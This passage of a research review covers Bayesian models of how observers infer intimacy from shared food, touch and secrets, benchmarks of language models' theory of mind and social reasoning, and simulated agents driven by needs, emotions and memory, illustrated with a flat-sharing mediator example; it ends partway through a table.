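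The observer can also use these numbers to infer how much the pair want the burrito or whether the knife is far away. If the observer knows that the knife is far away and that the pair are colleagues, biting raises the probability that they want the burrito a lot from 0.5 to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.21) = 0.67. For friends it rises only to 0.56, since friends need less of a reason to bite. If the observer knows that the desire is moderate but not where the knife is, biting raises the probability that the knife is far away to 0.70 for colleagues and 0.61 for friends.

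Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced ones. Their "vanilla" model has no discomfort term, so colleagues and friends are equally likely to bite and the observer's belief stays at 0.5 in every row. The "discomfort-only" model leaves out desire and effort, so with the numbers above, the belief is 0.86 in every row, however hungry the pair are and wherever the knife is.

### Six experiments

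Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States, after registering their plans publicly. Each participant read 16 stories. In one, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game with only enough cash for one hot dog. They either go without, cut it in half with a knife, or take turns biting it. Participants made judgments before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers analysed how the judgments changed.

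| Experiment | Participants | Stories | Given | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 481 | Food | Relationship, effort | Desire |
| 1b | 237 | Food | Relationship | Desire, effort |
| 2a | 239 | Food | Desire, effort | Relationship |
| 2b | 120 | Food | Desire | Relationship, effort |
| 3a | 239 | Other | Relationship | Desire, effort |
| 3b | 238 | Other | Desire | Relationship, effort |

"Effort" here means how hard it was to share in the less intimate way, for example whether knives were beside the hot-dog stand or only across the arena.

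People's judgments changed in the same directions as in the burrito example. They took sharing as stronger evidence of desire for the food when the relationship was formal, and declining to share as stronger evidence of indifference to it when the relationship was intimate. Biting from the same food suggested intimacy, but less so if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get.

The full model's predictions correlated with participants' average changes in belief at 0.991 in experiments 1a and 1b, 0.987 in 2a and 2b, and 0.988 in 3a and 3b. The averages from one half of the participants correlated with those from the other half at 0.996 or 0.997, so there was little room for improvement. Chen and colleagues predicted each story with weights fitted to the other 15, so they never tested the model on a story they had used to fit it. As expected, the vanilla model could not infer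 relationships, and its inferences about desire hardly changed with the relationship. The discomfort-only model inferred intimacy in the right direction but did not account for hunger or effort.

These correlations are for averages over all 16 stories and many people. Individual answers varied much more. The story and its facts explained 24 to 50 per cent of the variation, depending on the judgment, and the rest came from differences between answers to identical questions. A mediator using the model to guess how Chloe would interpret something Ben did would therefore be wrong far more often than a correlation of 0.99 suggests.

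The evidence for the discomfort term is also stronger for some judgments than for others. Chen and colleagues originally planned to compare the models mainly by how probable they made each participant's answers, but later switched to correlations between averages. After examining the model's errors, they also added a rule that gives more weight to the most relevant alternatives when an action is surprising. Under the original plan, the full model was not reliably better than the vanilla one in experiments 1b and 3a, where participants judged desire and effort, and it was only slightly better than the discomfort-only model in experiment 2a. The evidence for the full model's advantage in those experiments therefore comes mainly from the pattern of averages, which Chen and colleagues consider the more important test of the theory.

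### From food to touch, space and privacy

People might judge shared food by a special rule about saliva or disgust. To check, Chen and colleagues wrote 16 stories about other ways of being exposed to someone:

- **Touch and bodily substances**, such as using the same lip ointment or rubbing sunscreen into someone's back.
- **Space**, such as sleeping under one blanket or changing clothes near each other.
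- **Privacy**, such as describing a painful breakup or handing over an unlocked phone.

Each story again included a way to avoid the exposure that took more effort. Marcus, who has forgotten his own lip ointment, can wash his hands and apply Priya's with a fingertip. Someone who doesn't want to reveal a secret can give a longer and vaguer account, and the model counts the extra talking as effort.

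People's judgments followed broadly the same pattern in all three areas. When Chen and colleagues kept the utility weights from the food experiments and refitted only the settings for how observers respond, the correlation was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to the new stories. They had not planned this analysis, but it is good evidence that people reason similarly about sharing a fork and sharing a secret. An agent in the flat could therefore use what Ana and Chloe are willing to tell each other to help guess whether they would share a room on a trip.

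### Limits of the intimacy model

All the participants lived in the United States, the stories described familiar American situations, and the researchers told the language model to answer as an ordinary American adult. In some cultures, people who barely know each other eat from a common dish, kiss on the cheek or discuss their salaries. Chen and colleagues suggest that intimacy may reduce discomfort everywhere, while cultures differ in which actions they consider risky. Testing this hypothesis would require ratings of risk from the communities concerned.

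Intimacy is also only one dimension of a relationship. Rank may affect who makes an offer first and whether people take turns. If Ana holds the lease, Ben may hesitate to borrow her towel for reasons unrelated to how close they are. Welfare weights and intimacy are hard to separate too. Earlier research found that people are more comfortable sharing a cup with someone they value, even if that person is an honest stranger. Perhaps the benefits of a good partner outweigh the risk of infection, or people tend to be closer to those they value and closeness reduces the discomfort. The model could represent either explanation, but the six experiments didn't test one against the other.

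The model treats the pair as a single planner with one desire and one level of intimacy. This works for an observer who is asked about "their relationship", but it cannot represent two people who disagree about how close they are. Ben might use Ana's towel because he thinks of her as a friend, while she thinks of him as someone who answered an advertisement. A mediator would need to estimate each person's view separately. Chen and colleagues note that separate beliefs matter most when someone goes along with an action reluctantly or without consenting to it. They add that sharing can create closeness as well as reveal it, which the model also leaves out.

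The participants were judging strangers in stories, so their judgments could not be checked against how Carissa and Josh felt about the hot dog. In a real pair, Josh might have taken a bite because refusing seemed rude, and observers would probably still think the two were close. A program that matched those observers perfectly would make the same mistake, and might then predict that Josh would happily share a tent with her.

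## Tests of theory of mind and social skill in language models

Many tests of how well language models understand minds are based on the false-belief task that psychologists devised for children. In one written version, Chloe finds a closed, opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she expects to find chocolate inside.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 93 per cent on theory-of-mind questions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares this to the level of a nine-year-old. The model might have seen similar stories in its training text, so for a later version of the study a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. GPT-4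 was the stronger model, so the lower age probably reflects a harder test.

Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, altered a false-belief test by making the bag transparent, so that Chloe could see the popcorn inside and had no false belief. GPT-3.5 often failed to account for such changes. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other indirect remarks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ullman found the failures in GPT-3.5, while the best results came from GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced both. Size also seems to matter. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 openly available models in which larger ones were more sensitive to what a character knows.

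### Written tests in 2026

By 2026 the best models answered most written questions about people's mental states correctly. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, on 1,420 questions from DynToM, a set of stories in which characters' beliefs, emotions and intentions change from scene to scene. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, with 84 per cent correct overall, but it got only 44 per cent right on questions about why a mental state had changed. A mediator needs such explanations, because knowing that someone has become angry is not enough to work out what would calm them.

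*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Models read part of a conversation and chose, from four descriptions, what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how far the speaker trusted the other person. Gemini 3 Pro was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, and GPT-5 93 to 95 per cent. GPT-5 did worst on trust, at 84 per cent. Both models are now out of date, as Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026 and OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6.

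### From a mental state to a forecast

DialToM also includes the reverse task. The model receives a description of a speaker's mental state, without the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations fits it. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 80 to 87 per cent, but GPT-5 scored only 15 to 17 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the other 12 models also did no better than guessing.

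A score below chance means that the model favoured the wrong options, which an older model, GPT-4o, had written to resemble the real continuation. When Yadav and colleagues replaced these options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's scores rose to between 62 and 95 per cent, because it could recognise the right subject even though it could not identify the right reaction.

Gemini 3 Pro's success does not seem to come from memory. When the researchers changed the description so that no continuation fitted, it chose "none of the above" 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Mistral 24B, a weaker model, scored 6 per cent on the counselling items without help, 60 per cent after reading Gemini's written reasoning, and 7 per cent after reading GPT-5's.

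On a sample of 20 items, a professional counsellor got all 20 right, while a second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. The best model therefore looks roughly comparable to an expert, though 20 items is very few. The researchers had also discarded nearly half of the original forecasting items because checkers didn't agree on them well enough. Real conversations often have several plausible continuations, so they would be harder to forecast than the items that remained.

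In other ways the test is harder than real life, because the model doesn't see the conversation, which a mediator would have. RecToM provides that history. It is a set of dialogues in which one person recommends things to another, and models read what has been said before predicting what either person will do next. Wang and Tong found that Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 89.5 per cent on it. Yadav and colleagues object that models given the history can match topics instead of reasoning about minds. A mediator that relied on matching topics couldn't predict whether Ana would accept or refuse a guest curfew, because both replies would be about the same topic.

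### Acting on the prediction

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games to test whether language models choose well when they have to predict an opponent's behaviour. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Language models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to their choices, and GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted how deeply it reasoned about its opponents as they became more sophisticated.

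Older models earned less than people in the first game, but all improved when the researchers made them predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points a round, about the human level. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than random guessing. The instruction must therefore help in some way other than by producing accurate predictions. Perhaps it made the models less repetitive, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more.

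Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested cooperation instead. Two copies of a model each have a profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herb" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- **Both know both professions.** They should pick "herb", which relates to both.
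- **Only the baker knows the other's profession.** They should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of ovens.
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** They should pick "time", a common word unrelated to either.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, since superseded, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models scored only 20 to 30 per cent in the second situation, usually because the player who knew more did not account for the other knowing less. Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated the ten scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

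*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts small teams of agents in a simulated house. The agents know different facts, and each can enter only some rooms and send few messages. In one failure, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew. The table gives average success rates for four of the seven models, all released before GPT-6.

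| Model | Standard set: belief questions | Standard set: tasks | Hard set: belief questions | Hard set: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can state what others know without being able to use it. The hard set supports this, but on the standard set both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The difference between the sets may come from how the researchers made the tasks. A program wrote both sets by imitating examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set were tasks that earlier models had failed, compared with 80 per cent for the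 standard set. This made the hard set's tasks harder to complete, but its belief questions turned out easier.

The two scores also measure different amounts of work. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time will finish only 35 per cent of its tasks, even if it makes only small misjudgements about its teammates. Still, 37 of the 40 failures the researchers examined involved poor coordination over who knew what or who could do what. For example, one agent named the right cabinet only after its teammates had used the wrong one. A mediator could make the same mistake by learning that Ana gets up at five but telling Ben only after he has lost his temper.

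*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) added body language to this kind of test. In its game, a guide knows which of two boxes holds a reward and either helps or misleads a seeker, using movement, gaze, facial expression and, every third round, speech. After ten rounds, the box nearest the seeker opens. None of the 11 models tested, all of which process both images and text, both sent clear signals as the guide and followed them as the seeker. InternVL 14B, for example, usually moved and looked towards the reward when helping, but took almost no notice of such signals when seeking. Telling the models to reason about the other player's beliefs made no reliable difference.

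A hybrid program with a separate module for beliefs succeeded at both roles, though the researchers had built it themselves. They tested no human players, and the only language models they tested were open ones with at most 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

Language models can also fail to act on what they know in non-social tasks. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, correctly reported that something blocked its way in a grid and moved in that direction anyway.

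### Adding explicit hypotheses about minds

One way to make an agent use its beliefs about a person is to have it write down several accounts of what the person thinks and carry each through to a prediction. Wang and Tong's program, the Multi-Branch Mental Evolution Architecture, does this with a language model. Suppose Ben leaves Ana a note about the washing-up. The program would work as follows:

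1. It separates what happened from what Ana did, and lists the observable facts.
2. It proposes ways Ana might see herself and ways she might see the note, drawing on the event and on relevant past ones.
3. It pairs these views into interpretations and multiplies three numbers for each: confidence in her view of herself, confidence in her view of the note, and how well the pair fits the event. It rescales the results into probabilities and usually keeps no more than three interpretations.
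4. For each interpretation, it writes down what Ana would think and scores 40 aspects of her mental state.
5. It blends these scores with her earlier mental states, which can count for up to half. The weight of an unimportant event fades over about three days, and that of a very important one over about 60.
6. It predicts what she would do under each interpretation and averages the predictions according to their probabilities.

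Ana might read the note as an accusation or as a friendly reminder. Multiplying the three numbers for each reading gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the accusation and 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24 for the reminder, which rescale to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability that she replies angrily is 0.7 when she reads it as an accusation and 0.1 when she reads it as a reminder, the overall probability of an angry reply is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The accusation reading contributes 0.42 of that, so a mediator could see that rewording the note would help.

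Like inverse planning, this method considers several explanations at once. But it uses the language model to estimate what Ana would do, rather than a rule that derives actions from goals and costs.

The program scored 96.5 per cent on DynToM, compared with 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-Flash alone. On the questions about why a mental state had changed, it scored 97.5 per cent, compared with 43.8. The gain on RecToM was smaller, from 89.5 to 94 per cent. Wang and Tong do not name the language model inside their program, so some of the gain could come from a better model. Extra structure doesn't always help, since the best of five earlier methods they tested scored 80.9 per cent on DynToM, less than Gemini-3.8-Flash alone.

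They also removed parts of the program and ran it on a test they had written. Without the stage that proposes Ana's views of herself and the note, accuracy fell from 95 to 62 per cent. Gemini-3.8-Flash alone reached 73.8 per cent on the same test, so removing the stage probably broke the program instead of turning it back into an ordinary language model. A fair measure of the method's benefit would compare the same model's accuracy with and without it.

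### Role-played goals and their judges

Most of these tests have one right answer, but there are many good and bad ways to handle a quarrel. SOTOPIA, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives two agents characters and private social goals, such as getting a good price from a neighbour, and lets them talk. Judges rate each character on seven dimensions: reaching the goal, behaving believably, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, maintaining the relationship, following social rules, and gaining money or goods. Separate ratings matter for mediation because a person can reach a goal while damaging a relationship, as Ben would if he won his guest nights by shouting at Ana.

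People and GPT-4 judged the conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people fairly well about whether characters had reached their goals, but less well about secrets and social rules. An automatic judge could therefore miss rudeness or indiscretion that would make a real mediator unacceptable.

How researchers phrase the question also affects automatic judges' answers. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to remove poor examples from a set of household scenes. When they asked for marks out of five, more than 85 per cent of its marks were four or higher, so they switched to yes-or-no questions. Its answers then closely matched those of two of the researchers, with agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

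### Robots and conflicting values

Han and colleagues used the remaining 8,707 scenes to test how household robots would choose between human values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor to prevent a fall or try to comfort her. Ten models used in robotics received a picture of each scene and some background, then chose the next action from a list. By default, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

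The researchers then told the models which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when that value was the one behind their usual choice, but only 13 to 25 per cent of the time when it was a different value, which is about the rate expected from guessing. This was partly because the models failed to recognise which value each action served. But even when they recognised it, they followed the conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 per cent of the time. If Ana told a robot using one of these models to put her privacy before tidiness, it might recognise which action protected her privacy and still go into her room to clean.

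Training can fix much of this. After Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 70 per cent of the scenes, its score on conflicting instructions in new scenes rose from 18 to 78 per cent. Its score on a different test, of whether models follow a stated value, rose only from 48 to 53.5 per cent, so much of what it learned was probably specific to these scenes. The models tested were mostly small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Language models also wrote the scenes, the reactions of the people in them and the correct answers, so a high score does not show that a real household would approve.

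### Do the tests measure theory of mind?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The false-belief task suits young children, who have few ways to pass it without thinking about the character's belief. A language model may pass it by recognising a familiar kind of story, as GPT-3.5's trouble with the transparent bag suggests. Some researchers add that these tests rely on a consistency that language models lack. If a child says that Chloe thinks the bag contains chocolate, we expect the child to predict that she will be surprised to find popcorn, but a model might get the first answer right and the second wrong.

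Defenders of testing reply that varied, interactive tasks are harder to pass with such shortcuts. In Rocca and colleagues' word game, a model that always picks the word linking both professions succeeds when the players know each other's professions but fails in the other two situations. This is a good response to the objection that models memorise answers, and it makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's results more convincing than a high score on familiar stories.

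An agent can fail an interactive test for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as getting lost in the house. Juneja and colleagues therefore first gave every agent all the private information and rejected any task that the team still could not finish. Without this check, 51 per cent of the tasks would have been physically unsolvable. The check makes failures easier to interpret, but it cannot show how a successful agent reasoned.

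DialToM suggests that these tests don't all measure a single ability. Models that were good at forecasting counselling sessions were also good at forecasting emotional support and persuasion, with correlations of at least 0.94. The link between inferring mental states and forecasting was much weaker. The two rankings of models had a moderate correlation of 0.67, but Yadav and colleagues found no statistically reliable linear relationship between the scores. A model's skill at describing what Ana feels is therefore poor evidence that it can predict her response to an offer, so anyone building a mediator would have to test its predictions directly.

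## Simulated agents with needs, emotions and memory

A language model can often name what someone feels but still fail to predict what they will do next. Some researchers instead build artificial characters whose needs, emotions and memories determine their actions, then let the characters live together and observe what happens. The designers can look up a character's hunger or anger at any moment, which they can't do with a real person.

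### Needs as leaking tanks

PSI theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg have developed for over 40 years, treats each need as a leaking tank. When the level falls below a target, the shortage produces an urge, and the agent looks for an action that would refill the tank. *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022) gives its agents five tanks: energy, freedom from pain, affiliation (belonging to a group), certainty and competence. The leaks differ between agents, which gives each a simple personality. For example, an agent whose affiliation tank leaks quickly seeks company more often.

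The urge for each need is

urge = weight × (target − current level),

or zero if the tank is at its target or above. The weight is 3 for avoiding pain, 2 for energy and 1 for the rest. The agent then scores every plan it knows:

strength = (Σ urge × expected refill + urgency) × (½ × competence + ½ × chance of success).

The sum includes all the needs because a plan can satisfy one need and worsen another. Urgency is a bonus added when an opportunity or danger is close by.

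Suppose an agent's energy is at 0.6 and its affiliation at 0.5, both with a target of 1, and its competence is at its target of 0.6. The energy shortfall counts double, so the agent's urges are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for energy and 0.5 for affiliation. It scores each plan by multiplying the urge, the expected gain, and the average of its competence and the plan's chance of success. Searching for food is expected to add 0.5 energy, with a 40 per cent chance of success, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chatting is expected to add 0.6 affiliation and is certain to succeed, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The agent chats, even though its urge to eat is stronger. If it then notices food nearby and urgency adds 0.2, the score for food rises to (0.4 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.30. A new plan must beat the current one by at least 0.02, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth. Food now leads by 0.06,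 so the agent stops chatting and goes to look for it.

### Group cohesion in a PSI simulation

Volkmer and Alsabah released such agents on a map where food appeared at random. Each agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent it knew. A friendly exchange raised the score by 0.1 and an attack lowered it by 0.1. Attacking a friend also drained the attacker's affiliation tank, while attacking an enemy drained it little or not at all. They ran three scenarios nine times each: one group alone, two groups whose members began with scores of about −0.9 for each other, and two groups that began at about −0.5.

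In the single group, most of the violence came early. The designers had made a successful attack the best source of competence, so agents with no other pressing need hit their neighbours. This reduced their affiliation and health, and they turned to healing one another. Later they formed close friendships in pairs, which the designers had not programmed. Each pair swapped information beside a food source, stopped to eat and then resumed swapping. If a pair repeatedly rejected a third agent that tried to join, that agent lost certainty and competence and might then attack.

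When a hostile second group arrived, agents mostly attacked outsiders, and ties within each group grew stronger. The ties strengthened because agents had to move around more to find food and avoid opponents, which split up the pairs and brought them into contact with more of their own group. This is a more mundane explanation than the familiar idea that a common enemy unites people. Volkmer and Alsabah did not test a peaceful second group, so competition for food alone might have had the same effect. The shift of attacks towards outsiders is unsurprising, since the designers had given those attacks a lower penalty.

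Friendly contact between opposing agents developed in four of the nine runs with strong hostility and in all nine with moderate hostility. It usually began when a lonely agent met an opponent and had nobody else to talk to. Each exchange then raised their scores, which made the next one more rewarding. This might give mediators the idea of letting opponents meet in pairs, away from their allies, but the idea would still need to be tested on people.

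### Emotions as judgements of events

In appraisal models such as FAtiMA, a design for emotional agents, an agent judges each event against its goals, and the judgement produces an emotion. Campos, Martinho and Paiva (2013) used FAtiMA in *Conflict Inside Out* to study when incompatible goals turn into a conflict. They argue that this happens only when a person notices that the goals are incompatible, finds that the other person is getting in the way, and blames that person for the loss. Without some negative emotion, the conflict stays latent.

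In one example, a couple, Kim and Tom, have a dirty apartment. Tom usually plays football on Saturday mornings, which he values at +8. In one version, Kim values cleaning together at +8 and cleaning alone at +6. When Tom leaves for football, she gives up on cleaning together and cleans by herself, and the loss is too small to trigger an emotion. In the other version, she values cleaning alone at −5, so she would feel distress or reproach if he left. Tom has an accurate model of her values, foresees this and stays to help, so Kim never notices that their goals clashed.

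In the second version, Tom values cleaning at only +1. If he adds a fraction w of Kim's value to his own, football is worth 8 − 5w to him and helping is worth 1 + 8w, so he helps if w is above about 0.54. To choose helping, he also has to know how Kim feels about cleaning alone, because a devoted Tom who thought she didn't mind would still go to football. A mediator therefore needs to find out whether an inconsiderate roommate is unaware of the other's feelings or doesn't care about them.

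In *BEN*, Bourgais, Taillandier and Vercouter (2020) write appraisals as explicit rules. An agent is sad when it believes that something it didn't want has happened, and afraid when it only suspects this. It feels reproach when someone does something it considers blameworthy, and anger when it feels sadness and reproach together. Suppose Ana is certain that Ben played loud music, wants quiet with a strength of 0.8 and disapproves of what he did with a strength of 0.5. If her personality is average, her sadness is 0.8, her reproach is 0.5 and her anger is their product, 0.4. If she learns that Ben thought she was out, her disapproval might fall to 0.1 and her anger to 0.08, but her sadness would stay at 0.8 because she still didn't get the quiet she wanted.

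### Keeping feelings about people consistent

BayesAct, a model based on a sociological theory of emotion, starts from roles and relationships instead of goals. *Deliberative and Affective Reasoning* (Hoey, Sheikhbahaee and MacKinnon, 2019) describes how the model uses survey scores, from −4.3 to 4.3, for how good, powerful and active each role or action seems. Americans, for example, rate a doctor at 2.7 for goodness, 3.0 for power and 0.2 for activity. In the model, people act to keep their impressions of each other close to these expected scores.

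If one doctor talks down to another, the second doctor's power falls to −0.1, far below what a doctor expects. In BayesAct, an emotion is this gap between the expected and the current impression, and it indicates what would close the gap. The second doctor shows exasperation, and the first can repair the damage by making up. If a doctor harasses a patient, onlookers can try to stop it or decide that this person doesn't fit their idea of a doctor. In the flat, if Ben criticises Ana's cleaning in front of her guests, an extra quiet evening may do little to make up for it under this model, because it doesn't restore the standing she lost.

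BayesAct agents can also plan, and they rely more on planning than on feeling when they can foresee the results of their actions. In less predictable situations, they do what people in their role normally do. Hoey and colleagues point to experiments in which people cooperated more when the risks were hard to judge. They also propose an assistant for carers of people with dementia, because someone with dementia may forget facts about a relationship but remember how it should feel. The assistant might remind a carer that a new resident was a teacher and would respond better to questions than to orders.

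### Memory and reflection

With language models, designers no longer had to list in advance every action an agent could take. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants run on GPT-3.5. Each begins with a paragraph about their job, family and friends, and keeps a "memory stream", a list of everything they notice, written in plain sentences. The list soon becomes too long for the language model to read at once, so the program scores each memory and supplies only the best:

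score = recency + importance + relevance.

A memory's recency score shrinks by 0.5 per cent for every hour since the agent last recalled it, to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the agent stores it, giving 2 to tidying a room and 8 to asking someone out. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to that of the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

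Agents that relied on retrieval alone sometimes gave shallow answers. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a simulated student called Klaus named Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The researchers therefore added reflection, which runs when the importance scores of recent events add up to 150. This happened two or three times a day. The language model generates three questions from the last 100 memories, retrieves evidence to answer them, and writes conclusions that list the memories supporting each one. With reflection, Klaus's agent concluded that he was devoted to research, recognised that Maria was too, and chose her instead.

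The agents also outline their day, then fill in the details down to blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited people and decorated the café with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come, and five agents arrived on time.

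An agent for the shared flat could use the same kind of memory to keep track of real people. The links from conclusions to evidence would be especially useful, since Ben could ask why the agent classed him as careless and correct the entry that led to that conclusion. But if Ana made a promise a month ago and nobody has mentioned it since, its recency score would be almost zero, and the agent might retrieve yesterday's argument instead.

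### Adding needs, moods and closeness

Smallville's characters are hungry or tired only when the language model happens to write them that way. *Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) adds five needs, each scored from 0 to 10, along with seven possible emotions and a closeness score for each relationship. If a need falls to 3 or below, the program adds a description such as "very hungry" to the language model's prompt and uses the model's response to determine whether to change the character's plan. A character's closeness to another rises by one point after each conversation they enjoy and falls by one after each conversation they don't.

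The language model also determines which activities satisfy a need, and it counted too many. It classified 44 per cent of activities as fun, whereas human judges classified 10 per cent that way. It also treated a pharmacist's handling of other people's medicine as good for his own health. It was better at judging food, rest and whether a conversation had brought two characters closer. When Wang and colleagues started characters with one need at zero, those in poor health spent 156 per cent more time on their health, tired ones spent 56 per cent more time resting, and hungry ones spent 35 per cent more time eating. Lonely characters socialised only 12 per cent more, and bored ones had 9 per cent less fun than usual. Characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed, so boredom probably wore off early in the day.

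Emotions in this design respond mainly to the latest event. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) added moods that last for days and a personality that determines how strongly mood affects each new emotion. Characters with these additions stayed sad for longer after a rejected confession of love than characters without them, who cheered up almost at once. Dong and colleagues also let characters daydream. After a failed job interview, most characters took a walk or rang a friend, but one that could daydream might remember a book about animal protection and visit a shelter.

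Needs can also conflict with longer-term aims. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent should do first when it is hungry and the room is a mess. Their household agent has seven values adapted from Schwartz's theory, each with a fixed weight. A language model proposes goals that should bring the largest weighted gain across these values, and a conventional planner checks that the agent can reach them. Because the agent lives alone, Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and universalism, and merged benevolence and conformity into looking after the home. A version for a shared flat would need most of these five values restored.

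### From hunger to dinner

Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, combine needs, planning and memory in one design and compare its behaviour with records of real people's movements. The first part, motivation, uses Maslow's hierarchy, despite the weak evidence that needs follow a fixed order. Physical needs follow the equation

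N(t) = min{N_max, N(t−1) + Inc(t) − ΔN(t−1)},

where N is the strength of the need, Inc is its natural growth in one step, and ΔN is how much the agent's last action satisfied it. N_max is the highest value the need can reach. A high number here means a strong need, whereas in a PSI tank it means a satisfied one.

If hunger starts at 0.4 and grows by 0.1 a step, it reaches 0.7 after three steps. The agent then eats a meal that reduces hunger by 0.5. Hunger still grows by 0.1 during that step, so the new value is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. The equation sets a maximum for hunger but no minimum, so the same meal at a hunger of 0.2 would leave −0.2 unless the program corrects for it.

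Social needs and the need for safety depend on what events mean to the person, so a fixed rate of change would not suit them. The language model uses the agent's profile, memories and the latest events to estimate how much each event changed the need. For example, being turned down by a friend may raise the need for company.

The second part, planning, follows the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory on which people's intentions depend on three judgements. The language model lists possible actions and scores each from 0 to 1 for attitude (how much the agent likes the idea), norm (how far others would approve) and control (how feasible it seems). The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

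I(a) = w_att × attitude + w_norm × norm + w_ctrl × control.

Yan and colleagues give example scores for a hungry agent. The last two columns apply two sets of weights chosen here for illustration.

| Action | Attitude | Norm | Control | Equal weights | 80% on control, 10% on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Order delivery | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
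| Visit a restaurant | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The agent cooks when the weights are equal and orders in when ease has most of the weight. It always chooses the highest-scoring option, even when the scores are close, whereas a person following the Boltzmann rule would sometimes choose the second-best.

The third part, learning, has three memories. Stream memory holds events in order, action-space memory holds what the agent has learned about particular kinds of action, and state memory holds its current emotions, attitudes and location. The program links attitudes to the events that caused them and condenses repeated experiences into general lessons, such as avoiding outdoor gatherings in bad weather. To retrieve a memory, the agent generates a question, such as "What actions did I take after feeling fatigued?", and searches for the answer. The retrieved memories affect later needs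 and scores, so an agent that enjoyed a restaurant will rate it higher next time.

### Removing one part at a time

Yan and colleagues tested what each part of the agents contributes by removing it and running the simulation again, a method called ablation. For motivation, they compared the simulated movements with a week of real movements by 159 people in Beijing. Without the motivation part, the error in the radius of gyration, which describes how widely a person's travels spread around their centre, rose about 16-fold, from 0.023 to 0.371. The error in the number of places visited each day rose from 0.038 to 0.433.

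They tested planning on visits to friends in New York, and learning on travel in the United States during six weeks of pandemic restrictions:

| Part removed | Measure | Real people | Full agents | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
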